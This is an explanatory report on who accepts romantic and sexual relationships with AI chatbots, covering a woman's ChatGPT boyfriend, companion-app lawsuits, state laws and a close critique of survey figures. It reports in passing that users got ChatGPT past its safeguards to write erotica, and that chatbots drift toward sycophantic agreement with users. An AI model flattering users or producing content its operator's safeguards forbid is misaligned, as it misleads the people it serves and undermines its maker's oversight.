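# Who accepts AI intimacy, and what that means for regulating companion AI

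## What AI intimacy is and whose views are compared

Some people have friendships, romances or sexual relationships with chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. In surveys, most other people disapprove, and since 2025 a growing number of American states have passed laws about these products. One of the best-documented of these relationships began in the summer of 2024, when a woman in her twenties known online as Ayrin opened an account with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025) told her story in the New York Times.

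Ayrin saw an Instagram video of a woman flirting with ChatGPT and copied her method. In the settings, she told the program to respond as her boyfriend, to be possessive and protective, and to end every sentence with an emoji. It came up with the name Leo. She had plenty of friends and a husband, Joe, who was thousands of miles away in the United States while she studied nursing abroad. Soon she was spending more than 20 hours a week on the app, and one week she spent 56. She used it to revise anatomy, to get herself to the gym and to write erotica, which OpenAI had trained its models to refuse. "I don't actually believe he's real," she told Hill, but the effects on her life were real, so she treated the relationship as real too.

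The people who knew about Leo judged it differently. Joe was not bothered and likened it to his pornography and her erotic novels. Her friend Kira worried about the time and energy it took, while other friends thought it did her good. Strangers on Reddit asked how they could get the same results. Marianne Brandon, a sex therapist whom Hill consulted, treats such relationships as serious and real, and advises adolescents against them. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had instructed the chatbot not to engage in erotic behavior and that users could get around the safeguards.

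AI intimacy is a friendship, romance or sexual relationship that a person feels or enacts with an AI system. It includes romance played out as fiction, and feelings such as Ayrin's jealousy over women who existed only in Leo's replies. The person need not believe that the machine feels anything back. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of two chatbots and interviewed 30. They found people who were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities.

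An AI companion is any chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, whether or not its maker intended that. A companion app is a product that a company designs and sells to provide such a relationship. Examples include Replika, which dates from 2017, and Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are designed for many tasks, but some people also use them as companions. Leo was therefore an AI companion even though ChatGPT is not a companion app, and much of the legal difficulty comes from this difference between how people use a chatbot and what it was designed for.

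### How a chatbot becomes a companion

Every one of these products runs on a language model, a system that predicts the next word using patterns from a vast amount of online text. The text the model is given to continue determines its persona, such as a boyfriend or a friend. Ayrin's few lines in the settings accompanied her messages, so the model was predicting what a possessive, protective boyfriend would write next. In a companion app, the company has set up much of the persona in advance. *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling* (Marigold and Logel, 2026) describes how one of the two researchers signed up for Replika, picked the avatar of an attractive middle-aged man and named him Nate. Replika also lets people specify the type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner.

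Memory is harder because a model does not learn during a conversation. It processes as much of the earlier text as fits into its "context window", which for Ayrin was around 30,000 words, or roughly a week of talk. After that she had to begin again with a version of Leo that kept only the broad outline of their conversations. Details changed, such as the hair color of an invented woman in their shared fantasies, who went from blonde to brunette. Ayrin cried over each ending as if it were a breakup. By the time Hill wrote about her, she was on version 20 and paying $200 a month for a plan that gave her a couple of extra weeks per version. Products now reduce the problem by saving notes on past conversations and adding them to the text that the model processes.

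Many of the products can also speak. A woman in her 40s, housebound after surgery, told Hill that she gave ChatGPT a male voice with a British accent and then started to have feelings for it.

The last ingredient is tuning. Companies train their models partly on human ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreeable replies well, so the models drift toward answers that users want to hear. The industry calls this behavior "sycophantic". It can strengthen an attachment, but it can also spoil one. According to the Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times's follow-up, Ayrin noticed in January 2025 that Leo had begun to agree with everything, and she stopped trusting its advice. By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT. She was talking instead to people she had met through r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community she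 had founded, and she fell in love with one of them, a man who also had an AI partner. She told Joe that she wanted a divorce. This is one woman's story, and other things were going on in her life, but it counts against the assumption that more flattery always strengthens an attachment.

An AI companion's personality depends on a model that the company controls and can change at any time. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users complained so widely that the company temporarily brought it back. In *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), people with AI companions described companies' changes as more disruptive to the relationship than public opinion, their own social circles or the norms of their online communities. The study rests on 13 interviews and 43 survey responses from volunteers, most of them recruited through communities of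 people with AI companions, so it may miss people who had already given up their companions because others disapproved.

### Why "companion app" is hard to define

Ayrin set out to create a boyfriend, but many people become intimate with an AI without intending to. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) includes an interview with Vera (a pseudonym), a 44-year-old in Massachusetts. She started in 2023 by using AI for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was exchanging declarations of love with a customized version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose chatbot. She said she had not gone looking for a companion and that "it just kind of happened."

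Researchers at MIT found the same pattern in a large computational analysis of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Williams reported in MIT Technology Review that many members had formed their relationships unintentionally while using AI for something else, and that they were more likely to be with a general-purpose chatbot than with a companion app. The second finding is weak evidence about people with AI companions in general, because a ChatGPT user founded the community and taught her method there, so one would expect ChatGPT to dominate it.

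There are still good reasons to expect people to drift from using general-purpose chatbots for tasks to using them for companionship. These chatbots say "I", hold long conversations and write as if they had moods, and hundreds of millions of people already use them for work or homework. Manoli and colleagues found people using ChatGPT as an emotional confidant, and also people using Replika, a companion app, as a writing assistant. The two groups liked much the same things, including patience and constant availability that no human could offer.

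This makes it hard to draft a statute. A law based on how a bot is marketed would cover Replika but miss Leo. Most of the twelve state laws compared in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) are based on features instead, and apply to bots that seem human and sustain a relationship across repeated conversations. But whether ChatGPT sustains a relationship depends heavily on who uses it and for what. Five of the states avoid that question with broader wording that covers any bot simulating human conversation, apart from listed exceptions, but this puts a homework helper and an AI boyfriend in the same legal category.

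### The lawsuits behind the laws

Regulation came because teenagers died and their families blamed chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, CNN) reports her allegations that the company lacked proper safeguards, that the relationship had drawn her son away from his family, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Other families then sued Character.AI and later OpenAI, and by September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, which now employs them, settled Garcia's case and four others, which had included claims of negligence, wrongful death and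 product liability. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, and no jury decided in these five cases whether a chatbot had caused the harm. More suits have followed. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

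Character.AI has not survived as an independent company. In the fall of 2025, it said it would stop letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and on October 12, 2026, it filed for bankruptcy, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites both high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", and the chief executive conceded that the company had always struggled to make a profit. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block a sale because of what the chat logs contain. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reported that they count 2.1 million American accounts belonging to minors. The company's December 2 statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion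 of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names a winning bidder that will keep the platform running but will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The bankruptcy court has scheduled its hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

### Three publics

Joe and Kira form one group, the strangers on Reddit a second, and the therapist and the spokeswoman a third. These groups may hold different views, and researchers have to use different methods to observe each one.

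Lay norms are what the general public thinks is acceptable. Joe and Kira are part of that public, but the views of two people who love Ayrin don't show what the public as a whole thinks. The only good way to find out is to ask a representative sample the same questions. Most of those people will never have met anyone with an AI partner, so their answers are mostly opinions about an idea or a news story.

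Online norms are what people praise, permit or mock in the internet communities that discuss AI relationships. Some of these communities exist for people who have such relationships. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI grew from a couple of hundred members at the start of 2025 to 39,000 by December. Elsewhere online, people trade jokes about "clankers", a mock slur for robots and AI. Researchers can observe these norms without questioning anyone. Lee and colleagues collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, partly by taking the posts with the highest scores, which reflect approval. Rules and moderators' decisions are also evidence of norms. Moderators reviewed the survey questions before the survey went out, and the researchers dropped those about the companion's human-like qualities from the versions for two communities because they seemed to imply that AI is conscious. The communities also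 disliked the word "user", which they felt belittled the relationship. All this evidence is limited because it comes from people who chose to join and to speak. Impostors also responded to the survey, and the team judged only 43 of the 502 responses good enough to analyze.

Elite norms are what lawmakers, professional bodies, researchers, journalists and company leaders think acceptable. These people are few, but they write the laws, the clinical advice and the rules of the products, and most of their views are written down in statutes, guidelines or terms of use. They disagree with one another. Brandon sees a real relationship, but Julie Carpenter, who studies human attachment to technology, told Hill that people need to remember the chatbot is "not your friend". The psychologist Michael Inzlicht thought a companion could do some good but worried that people who get used to endless empathy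 will value their human friends less.

A company's stated norm may also be a business decision. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's rules counted explicit sexual content as "harmful". In October it announced that it would allow such content for adults who verified their age. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the principle of treating "adult users like adults". Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face, had already pointed out to Hill that companies want to keep people engaged because engagement brings in revenue. Altman may well believe in the principle, but we can't tell from the announcement alone.

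The three groups overlap. Some people who work in AI have bonded with chatbots, and a senator who votes on a bill about companion AI may also be polled as a member of the public.

### What people do and what they think right

In January 2025 Bryony Cole, who hosts a podcast on the future of sex, predicted to Hill that relationships with AI would be "completely normalized" within two years. That could mean that many people would have them, or that most people would see nothing wrong with them. The first could come true without the second, because people hide plenty of common behavior. The woman with the British-accented ChatGPT, for example, spent hours a day on it but would not let Hill print her name because of the stigma.

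A person's conduct can also differ from their opinions. Ayrin felt guilty about Leo while she was spending the most time with it, because she thought she was giving a program the feelings she owed her husband. Joe had never used ChatGPT and found the erotic messages "cringe", but he did not object.

Surveys of acceptance measure five things: whether people use an AI companion, whether they would be willing to, whether they approve of it, whether they tolerate it in others, and whether they want it to be legal. Joe would have said that he didn't use one but tolerated it in others. Brandon's approval depends on the age of the person concerned. A person's answer to one question doesn't determine their answers to the others. For example, someone who finds the idea of an AI girlfriend repellent may still think that the state shouldn't forbid adults to have one. Someone who talks to Replika every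 night may want the law to keep it away from children.

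## How surveys measure acceptance, and why their figures differ

Published estimates of how many Americans have had an AI partner range from 1% to 28%. Part of that gap comes from bad data, and the rest comes from pollsters asking about different things, which headlines don't show. It helps to look separately at what a pollster has to ask to measure each of the five levels of acceptance.

Pollsters can ask people directly about their past use of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey for the Pew Research Center, asked chatbot users whether they ever used one for companionship. *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), a poll by the survey firm Verasight, measured willingness. Questions about willingness require people to guess what they would do, and people guess badly about situations they have never been in.

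Approval is a judgment of right and wrong, and the pollster has to choose whom respondents will judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted for an advocacy group, asked voters about the companies that offer romantic chatbots, but not about the users. It also asked about legality. Good questions about tolerance are harder to find. Vantage Point's *Artificial Romance*, a poor survey by a counseling practice in Texas, came close when it asked whether a person with both a human and an AI partner is cheating, and whether that is acceptable.

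| Level | Source | Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using | Gottfried and colleagues | "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" Item: "For companionship" | 5,119 adults, February 2026 | 4% of all adults do |
| Willing to use | Verasight | "… how likely are you to consider AI as a potential romantic partner?" | 1,000 adults, May 2026 | 8% likely, 92% unlikely |
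| Approving | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Is it "acceptable for technology companies to offer AI chatbots that form romantic or erotic relationships"? | 2,076 registered voters, February 2025 | 24% agree, 61% disagree, 16% have no opinion |
| Tolerating in others | Vantage Point | Is having an AI partner alongside a human one "cheating and unacceptable", "cheating but it is acceptable", or not cheating? | 1,012 adults, 2025 | "Cheating and unacceptable": from 42% to 57%, depending on age group |
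| Wanting it legal | Americans for Responsible Innovation | "Should minors under the age of 16 be prohibited from accessing AI chatbots" made for romance or erotica? | 2,076 registered voters, February 2025 | 82% agree, 11% disagree, 6% have no opinion |

The approval and legality rows come from the same voters, so they can be compared. Since 82% wanted to ban children from using the product and only 61% called it unacceptable, at least 21% wanted the ban without calling the product unacceptable. The legality question covers only children, so a voter who supported the ban might want adults to have complete freedom or none.

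### Random samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, pollsters choose at random whom to approach. Researchers recruit Pew's panel by mailing letters to random addresses from the Postal Service's list and inviting the adult in each household with the next birthday, so nobody can volunteer. Because the researchers know each household's probability of selection, they can calculate how much a result is likely to differ from the truth by chance alone. This margin was plus or minus 1.6 percentage points for the full sample of 5,119 people, and it is smaller for a rare answer such as companionship.

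An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer questions, usually for small rewards. The pollster picks members who together resemble the population in age, sex, race and education, then gives extra weight to answers from groups that are still underrepresented. This works if the volunteers are like other people with the same traits. That assumption is risky for questions about chatbots, because people who fill in online surveys probably spend more time online than similar people who don't, and weighting by age or education can't correct for that.

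Weighting can also magnify one person's answer. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an opt-in poll of 1,082 adult citizens, used weights from 0.052 to 6.076, so one respondent could count for more than 100 times as much as another. When asked whether they thought they could ever have a romantic relationship with an AI chatbot, 1% said they already had. A single person with the top weight could supply about half of that 1%. The figure would be weak evidence on its own, but YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship* (2025), which put the same question to 5,484 adults six months earlier, also found 1%. The share was also 1% in YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have an erotic or sexualized relationship* (2025).

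Random selection has its own weakness, since most people selected don't reply. For the Pew survey, 12% of those approached answered the recruitment questionnaire, 74% of the people then invited agreed to join the panel, 40% of those were still active by February 2026, and 87% of the active members whom Pew contacted took part. Multiplying these rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. If people with AI partners are unusually private, the survey may undercount them. Still, Pew selected people at random rather than relying on those who volunteer for online surveys, which is an advantage when measuring online behavior.

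### From 4% to 27%

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults use chatbots. Of those users, 8% said they used them for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice, which comes to 4% and 10% of all adults.

Three months later, Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, reported what seemed a much higher figure, classing 27% of the 4,031 adult internet users YouGov screened as "AI companion users". The figure is high largely because the definition is broad. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the illustrated report on the same survey, people qualified if they had used a chatbot for any one of seven purposes in the past six months. These included romantic chat and company when lonely, but also amusing oneself, so someone who had only asked ChatGPT for a funny poem would qualify.

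Readers can undo this with the published breakdown. Among the companion users, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters, 20% when they felt lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Since companion users made up 27% of adult internet users, about 10% of all adult internet users had used AI for personal advice, 5% when lonely and 2.4% for romantic chat. The first two figures are close to Pew's 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship, even though Pew used a random sample and YouGov used volunteers. When Rainie and Husser asked the companion users to describe their relationship with AI, 45% chose the answer that compared it to a search engine or a calculator. Yet the press release, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, described the whole 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions".

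Probability samples sometimes give high figures too. AP-NORC (2025), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed a probability sample of 1,437 adults in July 2025 and asked how often they used AI for companionship. While 75% said never, 16% gave some frequency, four times Pew's figure. Chance in sampling can't account for the 12-point difference, and neither can growth in use over time, because AP-NORC's survey came before Pew's.

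The difference most likely comes from the question. AP-NORC asked "how often", which implies that a person does it at least sometimes. The lowest frequency offered was "less often" than several times a week, which 7% chose and which would include a single chat months earlier. AP-NORC also asked about "artificial intelligence", so people may have counted voice assistants. Pew asked about chatbots, and asked only people who had already said they used one. YouGov, like AP-NORC, asked about AI tools in general and got a similar result, with 14% saying they had used AI for "conversation for companionship". The same poll found 1% with an AI romance.

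Questions about feelings or flirting give figures in between. In Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025), 6% of 1,000 adults said they had felt "an emotional or romantic connection" with one. In Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI*, 11% of 2,000 adults said they had flirted with one. These results are compatible because many more people have flirted with a chatbot, perhaps to see what it would do, than would say they are in a relationship with one.

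### Where the 28% came from

A far larger figure circulated in the fall of 2025. Vantage Point surveyed 1,012 adults through SurveyMonkey Audience, an opt-in panel, and reported that 28.16% claimed at least one "intimate or romantic" relationship with an AI. The Independent carried the story, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* (2025) repeated it under that headline on October 2. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* was doubtful ("Survey says yes, instinct says no"), but it relied on the same survey.

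That category was very broad, ranging from a committed relationship to what Vantage Point called "a sexy casual chat". One participant wrote that they had sexual chats but did not see them as a relationship, yet the definition includes such people. Participants could also report other kinds of relationship, with the AI as a colleague, sibling or fitness coach, and the products they named include Siri and the grammar checker Grammarly.

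The more serious problem is that respondents may have answered carelessly. In Vantage Point's survey, 285 of 1,012 people (28.16%) claimed an AI romance, and they chose among 11 descriptions of their human relationships. The most popular, chosen by 34 people, was a committed relationship with more than one person. Only 25 people, or 9%, said they were married or in a similar long-term commitment, whereas 47% of the adults in AP-NORC's sample were married. If all 285 had clicked at random, about 26 people would have chosen each description, and the actual counts range from 12 to 34. The answers roughly match what careless clicking would produce, but they don't prove it, since people with AI partners may be young or have unusual love lives.

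Vantage Point removed incomplete responses and people whose typed comments showed bad faith, but neither check catches someone who clicks quickly through to the end. Its stated margin of error, 3.08%, is the textbook figure for a random sample of 1,012, but its sample was not random. Vantage Point also made arithmetic errors. The Independent repeated its figure that 53% of the people with AI romances were in a successful committed relationship with a human, but the four kinds of committed relationship on Vantage Point's list add up to 41%.

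YouGov's panel is also opt-in, but its figure was 1%, so recruiting volunteers doesn't by itself explain a result like 28%. That result also depended on a loose definition, and probably on a good deal of careless answering.

### Why rare behavior looks common

Careless answers inflate survey estimates of rare behaviour, because nearly all the errors are people wrongly saying yes. If 98 people in 100 have no AI partner, 98 can wrongly say yes and only two can wrongly say no. When the behaviour is common, errors in each direction roughly cancel, so they have little effect on the estimate.

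An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that 2% of adults truly have an AI partner, and that 3% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question without reading it, half of them clicking yes. Out of 10,000 respondents, 300 are careless and 150 of those say yes. Of the 9,700 careful ones, 2% say yes, which is 194 people. The survey therefore finds 344 people with AI partners, or 3.4%, and over two-fifths of them are errors. In general, if *p* is the true share, *c* the careless share and *q* the chance that a careless person says yes, then

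observed share = (1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × *q*.

If the true share were 60%, the same carelessness would give 59.7%, and nobody would notice.

A larger sample doesn't reduce this error, because the share of careless respondents stays the same. More answer options do reduce it, because they spread random clicks across more answers. YouGov's question about romance had six options, so someone clicking at random would choose "I already have" one time in six. If 3% of respondents clicked at random, they would add half a percentage point to that answer, compared with one and a half points on a yes-or-no question. Half a point is large relative to a result of 1%, so the true share in romantic relationships with AI may be lower than YouGov found.

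The errors also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the true share is 2% among both young and old, but 6% of the young and 1% of the old answer carelessly. The survey will then report 4.9% for the young and 2.5% for the old, which could be mistaken for evidence that young people are twice as likely to date an AI.

Pollsters try to catch careless respondents. AP-NORC kept 1,437 interviews and removed 89 because the respondent had skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the usual time or given identical answers throughout every grid. Gottfried and colleagues removed seven people. Careless answers are probably more common in opt-in panels, because members who joined for the rewards benefit from finishing quickly. But someone who clicks at random at a normal pace will pass most of these tests in either kind of sample.

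### How wording moves opinions

Opinions are even more sensitive to wording than reports of behavior, because many respondents have no settled view until a pollster asks for one. Asked whether an AI partner is "acceptable for lonely people," a respondent pictures a widower living alone, when they might otherwise have pictured their own husband. They may say yes out of pity for the widower, so their answer doesn't show what they think about AI partners for people in general.

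Asking whether people would consider something sets a lower bar than asking whether they would do it. Verasight softened its question twice, by asking how likely people were to "consider" AI as a "potential" partner, and 88% still chose the most negative answer. The scale offered three "likely" answers and two "unlikely" ones, so people answering at random would choose a "likely" answer 60% of the time. YouGov asked more directly whether people could ever have such a relationship, and 5% said "definitely" or "probably". The two firms used different wording and different panels but got similar figures, 8% for Verasight and 5% for YouGov. This is good evidence that few Americans are willing to have an AI partner, or at least that few think they are.

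Surveys that ask for a prediction get much higher figures. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reported on nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. Almost half of the young adults, and a quarter of people aged 55 and over, thought AI romantic companionship would improve human happiness through emotional support in the next decade. This is a forecast about other people, and someone can expect chatbots to comfort millions and still find that sad. The wording also includes a benefit, emotional support, but no drawback.

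Americans for Responsible Innovation's poll leaned the other way, toward disapproval. Just before the question about acceptability, it asked voters how they felt about romantic chatbots, and the choices ran from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned", with no favorable option. People who have just rated their worries may judge a product more harshly. But agree-or-disagree questions tend to draw too much agreement, which would inflate the 24% who found the product acceptable. It is hard to say which effect is larger. MacKenzie's press release for the group, *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds*, gave the 61% who called the product unacceptable but omitted the 16% with no opinion.

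Even the same people can give different answers within one survey. Early in their questionnaire, Rainie and Husser offered the companion users three descriptions of their relationship with AI, and 17% chose the one that likened it to a friend or confidante. Dozens of questions later, after asking whether the AI understood and cared about them, Rainie and Husser asked the same users directly whether they considered AI a friend. 31% said yes, and the list of key findings uses that figure. The first question offered an easy middle answer, a tool with which one sometimes has friendly conversations, which 38% chose, while the only alternative to yes or no in the second was "it's more complicated than that".

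### What shame hides

Some people with AI partners will deny it in surveys, as the woman who would not let Hill print her name probably would. Most of these surveys are conducted online, which reduces the problem because no interviewer is listening. Only 189 of Pew's 5,119 respondents answered by telephone. Others may sincerely say no because they don't think of what they do as companionship. Someone who tells ChatGPT about their day every night may think of it as venting.

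Shame lowers the survey figure and carelessness raises it, but there is no reason to think the two effects cancel out. In the invented example, where 2% of people have an AI partner and the survey result is 3.4%, about three-quarters of the careful respondents with AI partners would have to deny having one to bring the result back down to 2%.

Surveys can get around embarrassment by asking people about their friends. In YouGov's April poll, 3% said that a close friend had had a romantic relationship with an AI chatbot. As a rough check, if everyone had four close friends, and 1% of adults had had such a relationship and told their friends, about 4% of people would know of one. A true share of 3%, with two-thirds of them keeping quiet, would produce the same result, so the check can't rule out a modest undercount. But if the true share were 28%, nearly three-quarters of Americans would have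 at least one close friend with an AI romance, and almost all of those friends would have to be hiding it.

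## Why most people judge AI romance unacceptable

In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 61% of voters called it unacceptable for companies to offer romantic chatbots, but the question did not cover their reasons. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied what makes some uses of AI more acceptable than others by asking Americans about 100 of them, from drafting office emails to launching nuclear bombs.

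The 587 participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and matched the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person saw 12 uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of either 50 personal or 50 organizational uses. For each use, they first ticked which of five descriptions applied: it is risky, it benefits someone, it is dishonest, it is unnatural, or it reduces accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was. The researchers had tested 12 such descriptions on 120 other people and kept the five that best predicted acceptability.

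People rated acceptability on a seven-point scale, numbered in the paper from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 6 (completely acceptable). Romance with an AI robot averaged 1.89, sex with a robot 1.99, and romance with an AI that interacts through voice or text 2.11. Relying on AI for emotional support during a personal crisis averaged 4.25. One of the paper's equations starts from 6.44, above the top of the scale, so the ratings may run from 1 to 7, but romance falls in the lower half and emotional support in the upper half either way. About 70 people rated each use, so chance could explain the small differences among the three romantic and sexual uses, but not the two-point gap between them and emotional support. The list did not include friendship with an AI, and emotional support was the closest use to it.

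All three romantic and sexual uses were among the 16 least acceptable of the 100 uses rated. Romance with a robot scored 1.90, almost the same as letting a robot operate on patients with no human doctor present. But 96% of raters called the robot surgeon risky, compared with 42% for romance with a robot. Raters objected more often that robot romance was "unnatural", at 97%, the highest share for any use.

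### What the five qualities explain

To test whether the five qualities could predict acceptability, Eriksson and colleagues fitted an equation to 99 of the uses, predicted the average rating of the hundredth, and repeated this until they had predicted every use. The predictions accounted for 91% of the variation between uses. Predictions of how one person would rate one use were much less accurate. Their correlation with the actual ratings was 0.51, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

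They also fitted separate equations for different kinds of use. For the 40 uses in which a person does something with AI in private life, the equation is

acceptability = 3.90 + 2.72 × benefit − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.04 × risk − 0.11 × reduced accountability,

where each quality is the share of raters who ticked it. For romance by voice or text, the shares were 0.23 for benefit, 0.91 for unnaturalness, 0.19 for dishonesty, 0.46 for risk and 0.14 for reduced accountability. That gives

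3.90 + 0.63 − 1.45 − 0.22 − 0.48 − 0.02 = 2.36,

a little above the actual 2.11. The same sum for emotional support gives 4.21, against an actual 4.25. The equation therefore predicts a gap of 1.85 points between the two, and each quality's part in that gap is its coefficient multiplied by the difference in shares.

| Quality | Romance by voice or text | Emotional support in a crisis | Points of the gap |
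|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 23% | 62% | 1.06 |
| Unnaturalness | 91% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Dishonesty | 19% | 4% | 0.17 |
| Risk | 46% | 37% | 0.09 |
| Reduced accountability | 14% | 20% | −0.01 |

People mostly thought that AI romance benefited nobody, and they considered it only slightly riskier than AI comfort. Perceived benefit accounts for 57% of the gap in acceptability between the two, perceived unnaturalness for 28% and perceived risk for 5%.

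Comparing text romance with emotional support understates the importance of unnaturalness, because 58% of raters found emotional support unnatural too. Unnaturalness alone lowers the predicted acceptability of text romance by 1.45 points, three times as much as risk does. If nobody had thought text romance risky, the equation would still predict a rating of only 2.8. This is not a forecast, because the coefficients describe differences between uses and can't establish what would happen if people changed their minds about one of them.

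The split between benefit and unnaturalness is also approximate. Across all 100 uses, the more people called a use unnatural, the fewer saw any benefit in it (a correlation of −0.62), and when two predictors move together, their effects are hard to separate. The wording may also have favored emotional support, since "during personal crises" brings to mind someone in need, as "lonely people" would. And the equation predicts 2.40 for sex with a robot, but the actual figure was 1.99, so something outside the five qualities may count against it. Disgust is an obvious candidate, but the questionnaire didn't measure it.

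Ratings of other uses confirm that perceived risk alone doesn't make people condemn something. Of those who rated having AI manage one's personal finances, 79% called it risky, but only 7% called it unnatural, and its acceptability was 4.25, the same as for emotional support. Relying on an AI psychologist as one's main source of mental health support seemed risky to 81%, far more than for text romance, yet its acceptability was a point higher than text romance's, at 3.14.

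### Whether the reasons come before the verdict

Someone who finds AI romance repellent may tick "unnatural" and leave "benefit" blank to be consistent. If so, the 91% would overstate how much the five qualities explain people's verdicts, because people would have chosen the qualities to fit a verdict they had already reached.

Suppose, for example, that people call a use of AI unnatural 80% of the time if they oppose it and 20% of the time if they support it, whatever the use is. A use that 90% of people oppose will then get an unnaturalness score of 74%, and one that 10% oppose will get 26%. Unnaturalness will seem to predict acceptability very well, even though nobody considered the use itself when rating how unnatural it was.

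Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by averaging the perceptions of people who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, with each group weighted equally regardless of size. In the invented example, both uses would now score 50%, and the prediction would fail completely. In the real data, the qualities still explained 46.6% of the variation. The researchers put the true figure between that and 91.4%. The stricter test may well be too strict. If people oppose a use because of its risks, opponents will see more risk in it than supporters do, and averaging the two groups removes that difference.

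The two camps agreed fairly well on which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) and which were unnatural (0.59), but much less on which were beneficial (0.31). This matters for AI romance because perceived benefit accounts for most of the difference between how people judge it and how they judge emotional support. People who say AI romance does nobody any good may be partly judging its consequences and partly expressing disapproval.

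*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* infers from two studies that people start with a moral intuition about AI and find reasons afterwards. The studies covered four uses of AI, and for three of them, including companionship, most opponents disregarded the possible risks and benefits. In a later version of the paper, most opponents of AI also said their views would stay the same even if it proved beneficial. Most participants, however, did not oppose using AI. A single score for a person's general tendency to moralize AI explained attitudes to the four uses better than separate concerns about each.

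The finding about opponents is good evidence that many of them don't think their view depends on weighing harms against benefits. It is weaker evidence that nothing would change their minds, because they had to guess how they would react, as with the questions about willingness. The single score also doesn't show which attitude came first, because a statistical model of answers only shows which attitudes go together. Someone could come to distrust AI in general by reasoning about its harms.

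A single score is also compatible with the wide spread that Eriksson and colleagues found between uses, because the score measures how people differ from one another, not how they rate one use against another. A woman who dislikes AI art more than her neighbor does will probably dislike AI romance more than he does too, and both may still think romance much worse than comfort in a crisis.

Evidence can test the objections that AI romance is harmful or has no benefit. So far it gives skeptics some support. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people use AI for a month and found no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. If a later study found that people with AI partners were thriving, someone who had objected only on those grounds ought to reconsider. The objection that the relationship is unnatural would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on how users fare,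 though this leaves open whether it could justify a law.

### What "unnatural" may mean

The questionnaire didn't define "unnatural". Respondents may have meant that a relationship needs two parties who care about each other, and that a chatbot can't be one of them. *Why Most Resist AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2025) found that people rated AI companions above human ones for being available and nonjudgmental, the qualities that the apps advertise, but thought them incapable of things like mutual caring and so did not regard the relationships as "true" ones. On this view, the low score for benefit and the high score for unnaturalness have the same source, because if the point of romance is to be loved, a chatbot that can't love anyone can't provide it, even if it is pleasant to talk to.

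Some of the other ratings that Eriksson and colleagues collected fit this reading. People found it quite acceptable (4.75) to delete an AI companion that says it has developed feelings and asks not to be "killed". They found it much less acceptable to be consistently rude to a voice assistant (2.82), but someone can think rudeness reflects badly on the person without thinking that the assistant minds.

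If people are put off because they don't believe the machine has a mind, persuading them that it has one should make it more appealing. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) tested this on passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Everyone talked for 15 minutes to the same Replika character, Jackie. Beforehand, some read that Jackie offered social connection "without any mind or emotion behind it", and others read that the connection came from Jackie's "deep mind and emotion".

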